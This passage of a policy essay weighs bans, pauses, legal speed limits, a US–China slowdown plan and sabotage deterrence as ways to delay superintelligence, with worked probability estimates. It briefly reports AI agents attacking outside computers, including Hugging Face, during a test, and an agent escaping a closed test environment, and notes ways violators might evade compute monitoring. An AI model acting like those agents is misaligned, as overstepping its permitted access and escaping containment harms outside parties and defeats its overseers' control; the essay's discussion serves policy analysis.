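| Twofold | 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Threefold | 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Sixfold | 7.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Tenfold | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |

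A steady yearly rate may itself be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, to the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Such progress comes in jumps, so a limit could work for years and then fail within months. The gains were also much smaller in small training runs. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the improvement over ten years may have been only about twentyfold, compared with the 22,000-fold improvement an earlier study had estimated. Runs of that size are far below anything a ban would cover, but if the pattern holds for larger runs, small hidden clusters would benefit less than the average suggests.

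The obvious reply is to lower the limit every year. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members tighten existing controls without ratifying a new treaty each time. An AI agreement could copy this procedure, and Congress could similarly let the proposed department lower the American limit without a new law each time.

But adjusting the limit only works while inspectors can enforce the new one. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored would need about 40 years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. After five years of threefold annual improvement, 4.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations would be equivalent, and the same chips could perform them in 59 days. By then, inspectors would have to watch small offices and university departments too. Methods that spread one training run over many small clusters would make enforcement even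 harder. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled violator might evade both.

That is the main argument for restricting research as well as computing. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 16 H100s running for a year could match the original 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 3.3 years. If restrictions cut the yearly improvement to 1.5-fold, that would take about nine years. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and propose them only because they see no other way to keep limits on computing effective.

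Researchers could still move to a country that refuses to cooperate. If AI systems learn to do the research, interviewing human researchers will achieve much less. A planner should therefore treat a compute limit as a delay of a few years and research controls as a way to extend that delay.

### A sudden jump when the ban ends

Developers could become much more powerful during a ban without breaking it. If companies keep making chips and scientists keep publishing ideas, someone can combine them as soon as the ban ends. Bostrom calls this an overhang and thinks it could make the eventual advance more dangerous than steady progress would have been. People would also have missed the chance to learn from living with intermediate systems.

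The size of the jump when a ban ends depends on what the ban covers. The training compute of the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the combined gain is fifteenfold a year. If a five-year ban allows research to continue at that pace, and the chips available to a developer double every year, the developer ends up with 3<sup>5</sup> × 2<sup>5</sup> = 7,776 times the original capacity, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. That equals about 3.3 years of progress at the old rate, available almost at once.

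Suppose instead that the ban stops the growth in chips and slows the improvement in algorithms to 1.5-fold a year. The gain over five years is only 7.6-fold, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. So the overhang argument is strongest against a loose ban, and a critic who relies on it ought to prefer a strict ban to a loose one.

Governments could also end the ban in stages. If they had lowered the training limit as algorithms improved, they could raise it threefold every six months and test each new generation of systems. Developers would then take about four years to use up the 7,776-fold backlog. A staged ending would not be possible if the ban collapsed because a member withdrew, so the plan for a failed ban should assume that progress afterwards will be faster than it was before.

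### The benefits people would forgo

Bostrom's working paper makes the best-known case that a long ban would be a mistake even if it worked. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building one to a risky operation on a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal.

His simplest model supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

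(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces the danger. In the version without any discount for later years of life, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

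(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

If research cuts the risk by 20% a year, *r* is about 0.22 and the formula gives 9.8%. That means waiting 7.3 years if the risk starts at 50%, or about five weeks if it starts at 10%. Scher and his co-authors regard a 10% chance of extinction as completely unacceptable, so the two sides can agree on the risk and still reach opposite conclusions about a ban.

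The disagreement is mostly over whose lives count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. For them, dying of old age and dying in a catastrophe are similar losses, but extinction also prevents all later generations from existing. He notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be worthwhile when future people count. In the preface to the online version, he says that he left out that perspective and that any overall judgement would need it. A reply on LessWrong, apparently also by Bostrom, adds that he would not defend the narrower view as the correct one.

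A ban on superintelligence need not stop medical research, and the MIRI draft would allow AI systems built for specific uses. If these produced effective treatments for ageing, Bostrom's models would support a longer wait. The models also assume that if a superintelligence doesn't kill people, they will receive the medicine it develops, but some people might get nothing if a small group controlled it.

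Bostrom sees value in a short, late pause. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study an actual AGI, so he advises moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before widespread use. A pause that comes too early could also make people less willing to accept another when they need it. Barnett wants governments to act before AGI is built, because a finished system can leak and nobody can verify its deletion. The disagreement depends on whether a developer could safely keep such a system in a laboratory while studying it. The attacks by OpenAI's agents on outside computers in July 2026, which began during a test, are evidence for Barnett's side.

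This is one of the few objections that would apply even to a ban that worked perfectly. It is much more persuasive against a permanent ban than against one that ends when scientists can show the technology is safe. Bostrom worries that a temporary ban could become permanent, since politicians can always find a reason to wait another year. A clear test for lifting the ban and a fixed date for reviewing it would reduce that risk.

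### The power that enforcement gives governments

To enforce a ban, officials must know where the chips are, what companies run on them and what certain scientists are working on. A government could use the same information to harass a company that supported the opposition. Bostrom fears that strong enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism. A national ban that exempts security agencies could also move AI development into the military, where the public has less oversight and a coup might be easier.

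Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, international supervision and openness about how officials use the information they obtain. These safeguards work best in countries with independent courts. China doesn't have them, and the ban needs China's participation.

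Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a worldwide ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer the same objection in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* on the book's website. They point out that governments already forbid chemical weapons and control nuclear technology without becoming totalitarian, and that their ban would apply to governments too. They say a ban starting now would intrude on ordinary people's lives no more than nuclear controls do, but allow that if progress continues, someone might be able to do serious AI development on a laptop in ten years.

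This reply is convincing for the near future, but it weakens as compute limits erode. Large data centres can be inspected much as nuclear plants are, but inspecting laptops would mean searching people's homes. Legislators could set a minimum size in law, below which inspectors have no right of entry unless parliament votes again. If parliament refuses, the ban may stop working, so the plan has to cover that possibility.

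### What earlier bans suggest

People who think a ban is hopeless often say that humanity never gives up a useful technology. Their opponents can name several technologies that governments or scientists have restricted, at least for a while. The table lists the six cases that come up most often.

| Precedent | Result | What mattered most | How AI compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed | The leading country would not disarm before controls were working | The leader would again have to give up an advantage |
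| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Researchers complied until they had safety rules | A small field, a short pause, little money at stake | Few leading researchers, but enormous sums at stake |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | The Soviet Union broke it in secret | No inspections | Inspections are possible, but cheating could pay even better |
| Montreal Protocol, 1989 | Countries phased out nearly all the listed chemicals | Few producers, good substitutes, trade limits on outsiders | Few chipmakers, but only partial substitutes |
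| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Members destroyed their declared stockpiles | Inspections, and weapons of limited military use | The military value of AI is much greater |
| Bans on cloning people, from the 1990s | No confirmed births | Little practical benefit and widespread disgust | Many people want what AI can do |

The pause in recombinant DNA research is the most popular example of scientists restraining themselves. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The episode shows that a research community can stop quickly when it expects to start again soon, but it is weak evidence that a halt could last decades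 while companies lost billions of dollars.

The Montreal Protocol is a better model for a long ban. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. When someone started producing the banned gas CFC-11 again, scientists detected it in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A few companies also dominate the AI supply chain, but AI has no equivalent of air sampling, because a secret training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere. Refrigerator makers could also switch to other chemicals, but narrow AI tools would replace only some of what a superintelligence might do.

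The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked fairly well, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Generals had never found poison gas very useful against a well-equipped enemy, so they lost little by giving it up. Cloning is similar, since few people have a reason to want a cloned child. AI is more like nuclear weapons, because a government may believe that being first would give it a decisive advantage.

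The Baruch Plan is a worrying precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work, with no country able to veto punishments. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and in 1949 it tested one of its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that plans for an international AI agency or monopoly face some of the same obstacles. One difference is that only the United States had the bomb in 1946, while the United States and China both have advanced AI and both own many of the chips that would be inspected. That makes a mutual halt easier to arrange, because both sides have something to stop.

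Six famous cases are not enough to estimate how often bans fail, and nobody can count undiscovered violations. The cases do suggest that bans last when outsiders can detect cheating and cheating brings little reward. AI partly meets the first condition for as long as training needs many chips, but the reward for cheating would be large. There is also no clear precedent for permanently giving up a technology with as many uses as AI.

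### How long a ban might last

A ban has to hold every year, so even a small yearly chance of failure adds up. If the chance is 3% a year and each year is independent of the others, the chance of failure within 20 years is

1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup> ≈ 46%.

If a ban has a 3% chance of failing each year, it has a 78% chance of failing within 50 years. Its chance of failing within 20 years would be 18% at a yearly rate of 1%, and 64% at 5%. Even a well-designed ban could have a 3% yearly chance of failure. Six separate dangers, such as a secret project, a country's withdrawal or a breakthrough in algorithms, would produce that rate if each had a 0.5% chance a year of ending the ban.

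A ban's annual chance of failure would probably rise over time, since chips accumulate and algorithms improve. If it starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point every year, the total chance of failure is 28% after ten years, about the same as with a constant annual chance of 3%, and 70% after 20 years. A government that remained confident in the ban because it had held for a decade could be making a serious mistake.

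Bostrom has a more general reason to doubt that any ban would last forever. His "technological completion conjecture", from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If they neglect one route, progress in other areas will eventually make that route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For instance, someone forbidden to work on AI might benefit from better chips made for video games and from new discoveries about the brain.

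Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be too difficult to ever reach, or people might never develop the technology even while other research continued. The conjecture also doesn't specify when a technology will arrive, so it is consistent with a ban that delays superintelligence by 60 years and with one that fails next year. Nor does having a capability mean that anyone must use it. The conjecture is a reason to doubt permanent bans, but not a reason to doubt a temporary one meant to give safety research more time.

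### Seeking a ban and relying on one

The lost benefits and the power of enforcers count directly against seeking a ban, because people would face both even if everyone obeyed. The overhang can also count against it if the ban is loose. States that stay out, secret projects and limits that weaken over time are mainly reasons why a ban may fail. They are reasons not to seek one only if a failed ban would leave the world worse off than no ban, for example by putting the least careful developer ahead.

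Suppose that without a ban, superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, and that a ban has a 46% chance of failing in that time. Some failures would come late, so suppose that only half of them lead to superintelligence within the 20 years. The ban then lowers the chance of arrival to 23%. If the chance of catastrophe after arrival stays at 20%, as in the earlier examples, the chance that superintelligence arrives and catastrophe follows falls from 10% to about 4.6%. Careless developers or an overhang could raise the chance of catastrophe after arrival, but it would have to exceed about 43% before the ban increased the overall risk.

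On these invented figures, a ban would cut the danger by more than half, even though it is nearly as likely to fail as to hold. Whether that reduction justifies the lost benefits and new state powers depends on how a government values them and on whether the ban ends once it has served its purpose. But a 23% chance of arrival is far too high to rely on a ban alone. The $2 billion programme of backups and shutdown drills would still be worth its cost with the ban in force, even if its shutdown procedure had only a one-in-ten chance of working.

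## Lowering the probability by means short of a ban

Governments and companies can slow AI development or make it safer without prohibiting superintelligence. Some companies have already begun, so these measures could matter well before any legislature passes a ban. A measure may make superintelligence less likely ever to arrive, delay it, or make it less likely to arrive before anyone can control it. A delay also lowers the probability that superintelligence arrives within a fixed planning period. If arrival slips from 2038 to 2041, a plan that runs to 2039 no longer has to cover it, though the next plan will.

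Most of these measures would help if everyone complied. They differ more in what happens when one competitor refuses.

| Measure | Main effect on superintelligence | If one competitor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| More safety research | Less likely to arrive uncontrolled | The results still help everyone who uses them |
| A pause by one company | Later, by no more than the company's lead | The rival takes the lead |
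| An agreement among companies | Later | The others may give up the agreement |
| A national law | Later, and less likely to arrive uncontrolled | Courts can punish a domestic company but not a foreign one |
| A joint slowdown by the United States and China | Later by years, and less likely to arrive uncontrolled | The other side notices and resumes or retaliates |
| A threat to sabotage rival projects | Later, if rivals believe the threat | The other side attacks and risks a war |

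### Differential technological development

Bostrom proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, arguing that the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the dates. A country is safer if it has a vaccine before anyone learns to make the virus more infectious, even if both come sooner than expected. For superintelligence, the aim is to have reliable methods of control before it arrives.

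Suppose those methods need another 4,000 researcher-years of work, 500 people are doing it, and superintelligence is six years away. The safety work would take eight years and finish two years too late. Governments could close the gap by delaying superintelligence two years or raising the number of safety researchers to 667. A one-year delay with 572 researchers would also be enough. Real research doesn't divide up this neatly, since some problems need a new idea more than extra staff, but the example shows why a delay and a larger safety budget can substitute for each other.

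Moving researchers from capability work to safety work lowers the probability of superintelligence and helps prepare for its arrival. Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

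A delay is worth more when researchers have something useful to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares doing alignment research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk.

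It is hard to decide which work counts as protective. Training models to follow instructions began partly as safety research, but it also turned erratic text predictors into products that millions of people pay for. Funders can avoid some of this problem by favouring work with little commercial use, such as tests for hidden goals. Safety research has a big advantage over the other measures because it doesn't need everyone's agreement. A published method can protect people even from a company that refuses to slow down, as long as that company uses it.

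### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

OpenAI's first pauses of 2026 came in August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it stopped for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. After an agent escaped from another closed test environment in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It set no end date, and said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

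Anthropic also announced in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. For its next generation of models, it postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay, which would last at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve the model's alignment, and would wait longer if it was still dissatisfied in January. It has also held back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

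Six weeks is a long time for companies that, by Amodei's account, are rarely more than a few months apart. But a pause by one company delays the first superintelligence only while that company stays ahead. If the leader is *L* months ahead of the next company and pauses for *d* months, and both otherwise work at the same speed, the first arrival moves back by

min(*d*, *L*).

A company with a one-month lead that pauses for six weeks delays superintelligence by a month. After that, the date depends on a rival that may be less careful. If the rival is already ahead, the pause doesn't change the date.

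Outsiders also have trouble confirming a pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The blogger still believes Anthropic delayed something, because its stock market listing documents mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The pause affected a future model, so it could still delay superintelligence even though customers noticed little.

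### Promises to pause

A promise to pause, made in advance, could be more useful to a planner than a pause announced afterwards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

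The argument for the change is sound, because a company without a lead delays nothing by pausing. But if several companies reason this way and none has a significant lead, none of them will pause, however dangerous their models have become. The new policy is therefore weakest in a close race, when companies are most likely to cut corners.

A company can instead promise to slow down if all its rivals do the same. Tech Trenches describes Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June, as having this condition, and dismisses it as a promise the company would never have to keep. The criticism has some force, because if five companies each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 33%. Conditional promises still remove the fear of being the only one to slow down, and they would work better with a weaker condition. A company could promise to slow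 down once every rival within six months of it had done so, since a company three years behind poses little immediate threat to its lead.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) gave a more detailed version of the conditional promise. In this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They then study the capability, put safety measures in place, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Because the others also pause, a developer that reports a problem doesn't lose ground to them, so it has less reason to hide one. A rival can still benefit by breaking the agreement, and companies that would rather not stop have an incentive to run weak tests.

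### Pacing the frontier

"Pacing" has become the usual word for slowing AI development without stopping it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AI above a given level of capability appears in a given jurisdiction. The term comes from the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, a request for government support for an international effort to build the technical and legal tools needed for deliberate pacing. Supporting the letter mostly means supporting the ability to slow down later, which is a smaller commitment than supporting a slowdown now.

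Amodei went further in his September essay. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps, with training continuing throughout. Companies would admit outside evaluators, the democracies would coordinate with their companies on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, limited to what it could verify.

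Anthropic took the first step on its own, and OpenAI followed. The evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. This would let rivals learn whether a promised pause was real, though it doesn't slow anyone down. So far the access has been narrower than an employee's. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks both companies are doing something useful but have fallen short of the promise because they want to protect their trade secrets.

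Agreements among companies could also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A government could grant an exemption for safety agreements, but it would then have to make sure the companies didn't use their meetings to fix prices or keep new firms out.

### A legal speed limit

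On 30 November Amodei proposed replacing part of this voluntary system with law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei lists five elements, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, describes in some detail:

- Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
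- Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests.
- Evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
- The authorities could block training or use when capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The waiting period is the "speed limit", and its effect depends on how quickly companies build models. Suppose a new generation takes six months to build, and work on the next one can't start until the wait is over. A wait of 60 to 90 days makes each cycle a third to a half longer. If AI researchers later cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle three to four times as long, and a company would complete three or four generations a year instead of twelve. The rule is mild today but becomes much stricter if recursive self-improvement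 takes off, which is when people would most need the time.

In practice, a company would lose less time than this. Its older models could keep helping with research during the wait, and engineers could start on the next model without the newest one's help. A company might also improve a model in many small steps and claim that none of them produced a new, more capable model. And although the rule limits the number of generations, it doesn't limit how much each one improves on the last.

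Anthropic is trying a shorter version, a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies. Two weeks would add only about 8% to a six-month cycle, so the trial is more useful for testing whether such a rule is workable than for slowing development.

The fifth element could achieve the most, since it would stop a dangerous project for as long as safeguards lagged behind, but much depends on who sets the limits. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports and tests but doubts they would have any force, and thinks a company could easily game a risk report. He adds that Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy California law and another that it actually uses. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers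 Warn* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts think the whole package would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Casar responded to the package by again calling for a ban.

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the technology has benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks him to explain that last belief and to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. His answer to the second question would show whether he opposes a pause only because of China.

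American law can deal with an American company that refuses to comply, but it has much less power over a Chinese one. If China is about six months behind, as MIRI estimates, and the waiting period makes each American cycle a third to a half longer while Chinese companies keep up their old pace, the American lead would disappear in roughly 18 to 24 months. By then, the law would have delayed the first superintelligence by about six months, because a country acting alone can't gain more time than its lead. To get the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, the United States needs a longer lead or China's cooperation.

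To lengthen the lead through export controls, he wants Congress to block shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centres, and do more to stop companies from copying American models by training on their answers. If that doubled the lead to a year, the law could gain up to a year. The controls could also make Chinese leaders less willing to discuss a joint slowdown.

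### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the same day as Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

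OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence are meant to apply even to a system whose goals match its developers' goals. The company argues that alignment alone might not keep people in control, since they could not meaningfully supervise a system far beyond their understanding. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. One of its yardsticks is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

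Of the companies' proposals, this one comes closest to making superintelligence less likely to arrive at all. If nobody ever found adequate safeguards, the limit would never rise and would have the same effect as a ban. Altman and Brockman accept this in principle when they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

However, they don't suggest where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Without those details, a company that ignored the limit would get ahead of those that respected it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini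 models.

### The position of the United States government

The American government has so far relied mostly on voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord may make superintelligence a little less likely to arrive uncontrolled, because auditors can find faults that a company has missed. However, it does not limit the pace of development, and a company that withdraws faces no legal penalty. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would endanger the public.

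Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's CEO also wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

Trump has shown little interest in compulsory limits. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), two days after Amodei's September essay he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and wondered why an industry's leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. He has also argued that strict rules would let China catch up.

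The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than the accord. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would have independent organisations assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. The government could then stop one reckless company without stopping the rest. But a secretary who must wait until a catastrophe is imminent might act too late, especially in a fast takeoff.

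The bill grew out of a larger draft that would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Amodei and Mowshowitz both want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Their position makes particular sense if the federal rules turn out to be weak, since California or New York could still act.

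The November elections may change what Congress can pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a bill in the House, but Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. A plan for the next two years should therefore assume that any compulsory speed limit will need substantial Republican support.

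### AI 2040: Plan A

A national law can delay superintelligence by no more than the country's lead over others, so the AI Futures Project has designed a slowdown for the United States and China together. In its detailed scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040. The project recommends this plan but doesn't claim that it is likely to happen. The plan has four stages.

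**A deal by 2029.** Alarming new models and fear of unemployment make AI an issue in the 2028 American presidential campaign. The two governments quickly reach a crude agreement, then work out a more reliable one. They track AI chips and let each other see all AI research, so that no company can hide a dangerous breakthrough and neither government can secretly train a model to serve only itself.

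**Controlled growth, 2030–35.** Development continues, but AI is not allowed to advance beyond roughly the level of human experts. Governments limit growth by issuing tradable permits for computing power. Even so, the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s and some 200-fold over the decade, an average of about 70% a year. A citizens' dividend shares the proceeds, because by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs.

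From about 2035, when AI systems outperform the best human experts and work faster and more cheaply, the governments pause development of more capable systems and use the time for alignment research. Separately trained AI systems monitor one another, teams of testers try to defeat the safeguards, and researchers study what happens inside the models.

The governments allow superintelligence only after this work, in 2040. The plan is therefore meant to delay superintelligence by ten years and make it much less likely to arrive uncontrolled, but not to prevent it.

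The plan deals with cheating better than most plans do. Each side's newest computers stand where the other side could reach them, so a government that broke the agreement would risk losing machines it needed. A secret project would also have to compete with the permitted ones. A cheat with 100,000 hidden chips gains little if both countries already run millions openly, but could get far ahead under a strict ban that had shut down all AI development. But after years of permitted growth, the world would have many more chips and much better AI than today, so a collapse of the deal in 2037 could be more dangerous than one in 2030.

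The scenario's politics are harder to believe. A reader who replied to its announcement doubted that American leaders would accept its picture of a race to superintelligence by 2028. The reader argued that if they did, they would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands. The scenario's own assumptions partly support this objection, since a government frightened enough to limit its whole economy's growth would probably do more than inspect a few companies.

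In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo favoured regulating AI in the United States first and then inviting China to match the rules. The United States could then act without waiting for a treaty, but the two countries would have to agree before the American lead ran out. A six-month lead would leave very little time to negotiate.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

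Governments that can't agree might still restrain each other by threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start with spying and covert interference with training, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to bombing. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter every country from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments state clearly what would provoke an attack and build large data centres far from cities.

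The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack would have brought ruinous retaliation. The comparison is misleading, as RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), because under MAIM a country threatens to strike another that hasn't attacked anyone, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

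The difference affects how reliable the threat must be. Let *G* be what a country would gain by reaching superintelligence first, *K* what it would lose if its rivals responded, and *s* the chance that their response works. The country is deterred when

*s* × *K* > (1 − *s*) × *G*, or *s* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *K*).

Suppose the gain is worth 100 units. A 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter a country if retaliation would destroy it, a loss of 10,000 units. Sabotage that would destroy only some data centres, a loss of 10 units, must have a 91% chance of working to deter it. Rivals would have to discover the project in time and then stop it, so even an 80% chance of each would give them only a 64% chance of success.

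Those chances could easily be lower. There is no agreed way to recognise the last stage before superintelligence, and an important advance might be an algorithm, which satellites can't detect. A government could also spread its chips over many sites or bury them. Because companies train ordinary models in the same data centres, a nervous rival might bomb a project that posed no special danger. The attacked country, which might have nuclear weapons of its own, would then have to decide how to respond.

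Supporters can reply that a government that feared permanent domination would consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. That is a good reason for governments to discuss in advance what they would regard as provocation, but a weaker reason to rely on sabotage to delay superintelligence. The threat of sabotage may also encourage secrecy, and it does not make a system built in secret any safer.

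Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, in which each government holds back because it can see the other doing the same. Each could begin with steps that would do it little harm if the other cheated, such as exchanging reports of serious AI incidents, and accept limits on its largest projects only after inspections had worked for a while. If one government then broke the agreement, the other could resume development without bombing anything. Mutual restraint fails when a government can gain a decisive lead before anyone notices, so it requires more inspection as AI improves faster.

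## Choosing the warning signs that set the plan in motion

A waiting period, a shutdown order or a joint slowdown only helps if someone starts it in time. AI has no warning sign as reliable as the river gauge a town uses to watch for floods. Most of the available signs come from companies that would lose money if the plan were triggered, and each sign can fail in a different way. A plan should therefore watch several signs, tie less disruptive actions to the early ones, and reserve the most disruptive actions for when independent signs agree.

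### What makes a trigger usable

A usable trigger is a sign that people can observe, that a developer can't easily fake or avoid, and that appears early enough for the response to work. The plan must also name the action that follows and the person who orders it. "AI becomes dangerous" meets almost none of these requirements. "An AI agent has entered an outside computer without permission" is much better, because people can confirm it from logs and the plan can require the developer's duty officer to stop the run within the hour.

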